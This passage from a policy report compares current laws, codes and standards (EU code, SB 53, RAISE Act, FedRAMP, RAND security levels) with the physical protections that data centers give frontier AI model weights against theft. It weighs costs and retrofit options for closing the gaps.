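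This goes further than any American law on weights, and the inspections resemble a measure that RAND first requires at SL3. But the code doesn't specify how long a barrier must hold or how soon guards must arrive. Signatories may also replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. A developer that rents its machines would have to get its supplier to limit access and allow inspections, which may be difficult if the supplier refuses customer tours.

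Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed the code, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign but must still comply with the Act. Signatories give their full security framework to the EU's AI Office, while the public may see only a summary, such as OpenAI's. Outsiders therefore depend largely on the AI Office to notice a weak supplier contract. METR (2025) published a template for such a framework, which says independent outside assessment "may inform decisions" but does not require it.

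### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main security duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use cybersecurity to protect unreleased weights from unauthorized changes or transfers. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail its plans under the law.

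SB 53 doesn't set a minimum level of security, but developers face financial penalties if they break the commitments in their published frameworks, as Anthropic noted when it endorsed the bill. This makes it harder for a company to drop a safeguard quietly. It also gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep the framework vague, because a promise of "appropriate" security, unlike a promise that guards will arrive within five minutes, is probably impossible to break.

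Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury, so a developer might not have to report that a spy had copied its weights.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that lawmakers passed in June 2025 came closer to setting physical security duties. It would have required developers to describe their "administrative, technical, and physical" protections against unauthorized access, including by sophisticated attackers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and the amended law largely follows California's SB 53. It shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours but still lets developers choose their own level of security.

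### The January 2025 export rule

The United States briefly had a rule that would have required protection of model weights. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It restricted exports of advanced AI chips and, for the first time, of the weights of the most powerful closed models (trained with more than 10²⁶ operations).

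The rule attached security conditions to storing such weights abroad. Companies that wanted standing approval to import large numbers of chips also had to secure their data centers, with FedRAMP High as the benchmark. A standard for government cloud services would thus have become a condition for building AI data centers in much of the world. It would have been a modest standard for protecting weights, because FedRAMP High does not require operators to test physical security through attempted break-ins.

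Most of the requirements never took effect. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. The department argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries.

No US measure adopted in 2026 appears to set physical standards for buildings that hold model weights. NIST's July draft leaves the building's physical security to a companion document, and Representative Harrigan's bill on Chinese carriers covers who may run a data center but not how well they must guard it. A developer can therefore probably keep its weights in an ordinary American data center without breaking any AI law, unless its published framework promises better protection.

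## Published practice compared with weight-protection requirements

No US AI law appears to set a physical standard for buildings that hold model weights, so a developer has to compare operators' disclosures with requirements that are mostly voluntary. The table makes this comparison for ten measures. "Not public" means that Google, Microsoft and AWS don't disclose whether their ordinary commercial halls have the measure, though they may have it.

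The FedRAMP column lists the requirements for Class D, the successor to FedRAMP High, except for the vetting entry, which comes from NIST's High baseline. Red Zones are the hardened areas in the SL5 draft.

| Measure | What hyperscalers publish | FedRAMP High | RAND's SL3 and SL4 | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter | Fences, guards and cameras, though AWS's measures vary by site. Crash ratings not public | Checks at entry points. No barrier required | SL3: two locked entrances or staffed checkpoints on every path. SL4: people and electronic systems guard every route | Layers of detection before the Red Zone, such as fences |
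| Vestibules | Google has them. Not public for Microsoft and AWS | Not required | Not specified | At every Red Zone entry and exit |
| Biometric entry | All three list it. Error rates not public | Not required | Not specified | Multi-factor authentication, with no mention of biometrics |
| Unescorted access | People with an approved need | People on the access list. The provider decides when visitors need escorts | SL4: no one or two people can get in without further approval | Only people with the highest private clearance |
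| Two people present | Not public, except when a drive leaves Microsoft's secured space | Not required | Not required until SL5 | At all times |
| Alarms and response time | Alarms and staff around the clock. Response times not public | Alarms and surveillance equipment, with no time limit | SL3: frequent searches for intruders and break-in tests, with no time limit | Sensors on every way in, motion detectors, and response within 5 or 15 minutes |
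| Walls and openings | Not public | Not required | SL4: a separate room, away from thin shared walls and out of view from windows | Continuous walls, floor and ceiling, with protected openings |
| Signal emissions | Not public | Not required | SL4: protection against the simplest attacks | Shielding around the room and the racks, and power conditioning |
| Rack protection | Microsoft locks and films racks, and Google encloses some. Rack measures not public for AWS | Access control and monitoring at the machines | SL3: machines not shared with other organizations. SL4: no phones or laptops nearby | Shielded racks and tamper-resistant chips |
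| Personnel vetting | Background checks. Details not public | Screening before access, on the provider's terms | SL3: screening every six months for sensitive roles. SL4: a reliability program | Disclosure form, interviews and screening every 13 months |

Hyperscalers' published practices come closest to the requirements for entry control. All three companies list biometrics, which none of the standards in the table specifically requires, and Google's circle locks serve much the same purpose as the vestibules in the SL5 draft. Much less is public about what surrounds the machines and who works near them.

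FedRAMP High certification alone doesn't bring a building up to Security Level 4 (SL4) or above, because FedRAMP High's controls are only part of the roughly 40 measures that RAND adds at SL4.

### Enclosing the hall and blocking its emissions

In the example building, an intruder who triggers the first alarm at the data hall door still needs 3 minutes, including 2 minutes to get through the door. If breaking through the wall beside the door took only 30 seconds, guards would have less than 90 seconds to arrive.

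None of the three hyperscalers publishes how it builds the walls, floor and ceiling of an ordinary data hall. The SL5 draft requires a continuous enclosure but sets no minimum time that it must resist forced entry, so a developer would need to ask the operator for that figure as well as the construction details.

The gap is wider for emissions. FedRAMP High doesn't require any protection against spying through them, and SL4 mainly involves keeping untrusted devices and onlookers away from the machines. IAPS thinks today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against such spying. It adds that independent researchers have trouble checking because manufacturers keep their designs private.

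A large campus gets some protection from its land, because signals weaken with distance. In open space, matching a shield rated at A decibels (dB) by distance alone means multiplying the spy's distance by

distance factor = 10^(A/20)

The SL5 draft's 100 dB rack shield reduces the power a spy receives by about as much as moving the spy 100,000 times farther away. A spy 1 meter from a shielded rack would receive about as much power as one 100 kilometers from an unshielded rack. A fence that keeps the spy 300 meters away reduces received power by about 50 dB compared with a distance of 1 meter.

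That is a real obstacle for someone outside the fence, but it does nothing against a receiver hidden in the next room. Until an operator can install shielding, routine searches for hidden devices would be a sensible partial substitute. RAND recommends these searches at SL3 and above, for example once a month.

### Vetting staff and working in pairs

SL3 calls for background checks on all employees and extensive screening every six months for anyone with access to weights or other sensitive systems. RAND also expects matching security from suppliers whose staff could reach sensitive material. A developer aiming for SL3 would therefore have to ask how its cloud company vets technicians. At SL4, people with direct access to the weights go through a program comparable to the US government's program for people who work with nuclear weapons.

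The SL5 draft is less strict than SL3 in one respect. It calls for rescreening people with the highest clearance every 13 months, more than twice the interval that RAND recommends for sensitive roles at SL3. The draft relies more on intensive monitoring between screenings and on duties to report foreign contacts and travel. These measures could reveal a new problem sooner than a periodic check, though a developer could do both.

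The experts RAND consulted thought capable attackers would often succeed in recruiting insiders. The table shows their rough average estimates of the chance that one operation succeeds against an arbitrary target.

| Method | Major criminal group or industrial spies (OC3) | Typical state operation (OC4) | Top-priority state operation (OC5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribery or willing cooperation | 60–80% | 60–80% | More than 80% |
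| Extortion | 60–80% | 60–80% | More than 80% |
| Placing an agent among job candidates | Up to 20% | 40–60% | More than 80% |

These estimates aren't specific to well-run data centers, where the risk could be lower. They still suggest that operators can't rely on vetting alone and should have someone watch anyone working at a rack.

A two-person rule provides that second observer, yet none of the 51 items in NIST's PE family requires two people to be present. This may be the easiest of the large gaps to close. Equinix already offers two-person entry for private cages. The main expense is staff. Keeping two people in each of 32 halls around the clock would take about 270 full-time employees before allowing for vacations (2 × 168 × 32 ÷ 40). An operator could reduce that number by leaving halls empty and locked except during repairs.

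Colleagues can also notice warning signs over time. RAND cites a Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking information, which found that people had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest in almost 40 percent of cases. That is a good reason to make reporting easy, but colleagues may see nothing wrong in most cases.

### What NIST's baselines leave out

The SL5 draft's three PE enhancements cover unescorted access, vestibules and emissions. None of them appears in NIST's Low, Moderate or High baseline or in any FedRAMP class, so an operator can pass an assessment at the highest of these levels without any of them.

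NIST's baselines also omit some of RAND's requirements for SL3, including attempted break-ins to test physical security and surveys for hidden surveillance devices (RA-6).

NIST may still consider the omitted measures important, because its baselines are starting points. All three of its security baselines include a control, PL-11, for tailoring the list to an organization's needs. An operator that holds frontier weights could add every missing measure and still follow NIST's method. The drawback is that the operator decides whether it needs them.

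Under control AU-6(6) of the High baseline, an operator compares its computer records with its monitoring of physical access, a check that might have exposed Linwei Ding's borrowed badge.

### The Foundation for American Innovation's gap analysis

In February 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, published a comparison of common security standards with the needs of AI training. It covered four NIST publications (SP 800-53, SP 800-171, the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 and the AI Risk Management Framework), as well as ISO 27001, SOC 2 and the control lists of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

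The analysis covers a data center with one owner and one tenant that trains frontier models. Its main finding is that the most common standards were not written with AI training in mind. Labs and operators therefore have to either treat an AI site like a traditional data center or improvise controls.

Most of the gaps concern networks and machines, but some also affect physical security. One is in the management network, which includes the baseboard management controllers that monitor servers. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a breach of this network can spread across a whole cluster. Google relies on these controllers for many of its tamper alerts, so a hacker who controlled them might be able to silence alerts from many racks before an accomplice opened one.

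Existing standards also don't adequately cover the protection of checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves during training so that it can recover from a failure. If a 90-day training run saves one checkpoint a day and keeps them all, the storage machines will hold 90 copies of the model at different stages. A developer that hardened only the hall with the AI chips could leave those copies in a less secure room.

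The analysis assumes a single-tenant data center, which is easier to secure physically because no other tenants share the hall. A shared building would have the same gaps, plus the risk from other tenants. But the analysis focuses on training, and copies of finished models are more likely to end up in small rented spaces.

This analysis does not prove that audited buildings are unsafe. The Foundation for American Innovation explicitly denies that the existing standards are wrong or insufficient, and considers many of their controls essential for traditional data centers. It recommends starting from NIST's High baseline and adding AI-specific controls. NIST has already produced an overlay of this kind for supercomputers. Guo and Tomlinson intend to build on it for AI, but their planned work does not cover walls, vetting or guards.

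### Are ordinary commercial halls good enough?

The

 physical security measures that operators disclose are probably enough to protect model weights from ordinary criminals. Fences, staffed gates, biometrics and cameras make a burglary risky, and a stolen drive is of little use without its encryption key. RAND's view that standard cloud data centers meet SL2's physical requirements supports this.

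Defenders of current practice can also cite hyperscalers' classified regions, which follow much stricter rules. A developer may not need one to improve on the default, since RAND's example of a suitable cloud network for SL3 is AWS GovCloud rather than standard AWS.

But a cloud region with stricter security doesn't protect weights stored in an ordinary data hall elsewhere. IAPS notes that attackers frequently breach even high-security government systems, so government security doesn't guarantee protection either.

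Hyperscalers may also have strong measures that they keep private, but a developer shouldn't count on any that an operator won't confirm under a non-disclosure agreement.

The main argument against relying on ordinary data halls is that public audit reports don't show whether a building can withstand an attack by a state. For SL4, RAND calls for testers with a proven record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services. The three hyperscalers' descriptions of their physical security include no results from such a test. The lack of published results is a reason for doubt, but it doesn't prove that their buildings would fail.

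Whether a commercial data center is secure enough depends on the attacker. An operator could probably bring a good commercial hall up to SL3's physical requirements through contracts and routines, such as dedicated machines and hourly patrols. SL4 would require at least a separate room. SL5 would require construction that no hyperscaler describes in its ordinary halls, so a developer shouldn't rely on those halls to stop a state's top-priority operation.

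### Cost, delay and retrofitting

There appears to be no public figure for the cost of building a hall to the SL5 draft or upgrading an existing one. The nearest is Nevo's figure of tens of billions of dollars for full-scale government data centers, but it covers entire sites and doesn't show how much the security would add to the cost.

Money may not be the main obstacle. According to IAPS, AI data center operators plan to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly in these facilities. One percent of $300 billion a year would provide $3 billion for security. Staff would add to the cost. RAND suggests a security team of about 100 people at SL4, compared with the larger of two dozen people or 5 percent of all employees at SL3.

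Delay during an upgrade could cost more than the construction. If a campus has $10 billion of machines that lose their value evenly over five years, leaving them idle for six months would waste $1 billion. Closing only one of 32 equal halls for that long would waste about $31 million. Upgrading a single hall for a finished model could therefore be affordable even if upgrading a whole training campus is not.

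Some gaps are also much easier to close than others. The last column is a rough judgment based on the work involved.

| Gap | What the operator needs | How hard in an existing hall |
|---|---|---|
| Two people present | More vetted staff and new door rules | Fairly easy |
| Slow response | Guards closer to the hall, or stronger barriers | Fairly easy |
| Limited vetting | Deeper screening, perhaps with government help | Hard at the strictest levels |
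| Incomplete enclosure | Work on walls, ceilings, ducts and cable openings | Hard and disruptive |
| Signal emissions | Shielding around the hall and racks, and power conditioning | Very hard |
| Tamper protection inside chips | New chips with the protection built in | Impossible with the current chips |

Thiergart and colleagues warn that operators can't carry out construction and other slow measures on short notice, and they want radio shielding designed into the building as far as practicable. Chip makers also have to include security features before they finalize a design for manufacture. IAPS adds that some features can only be built in from the start. These are informed judgments, but a published trial retrofit of one data hall would give developers much better evidence of what retrofitting costs and how long it takes.

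RAND advises a developer that must move up several security levels within a few years to start the slowest measures from the higher levels while finishing the lower ones. In a new building, that could mean running walls from slab to slab, leaving space for vestibules, and allowing enough room and cooling for shielded racks. The developer would pay for some capacity it might never use, but it would not have to empty a running data hall later to make these changes.

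A RAND report on governing frontier AI security warns that overly stringent requirements could limit innovation, keep out small firms and harm US competitiveness. It also cites competitive pressure as a reason to doubt that self-regulation is adequate. A reasonable compromise would be to require paired staff, fast response and break-in tests wherever frontier weights are in use, and to reserve full shielding for the few models a state would most want to steal.
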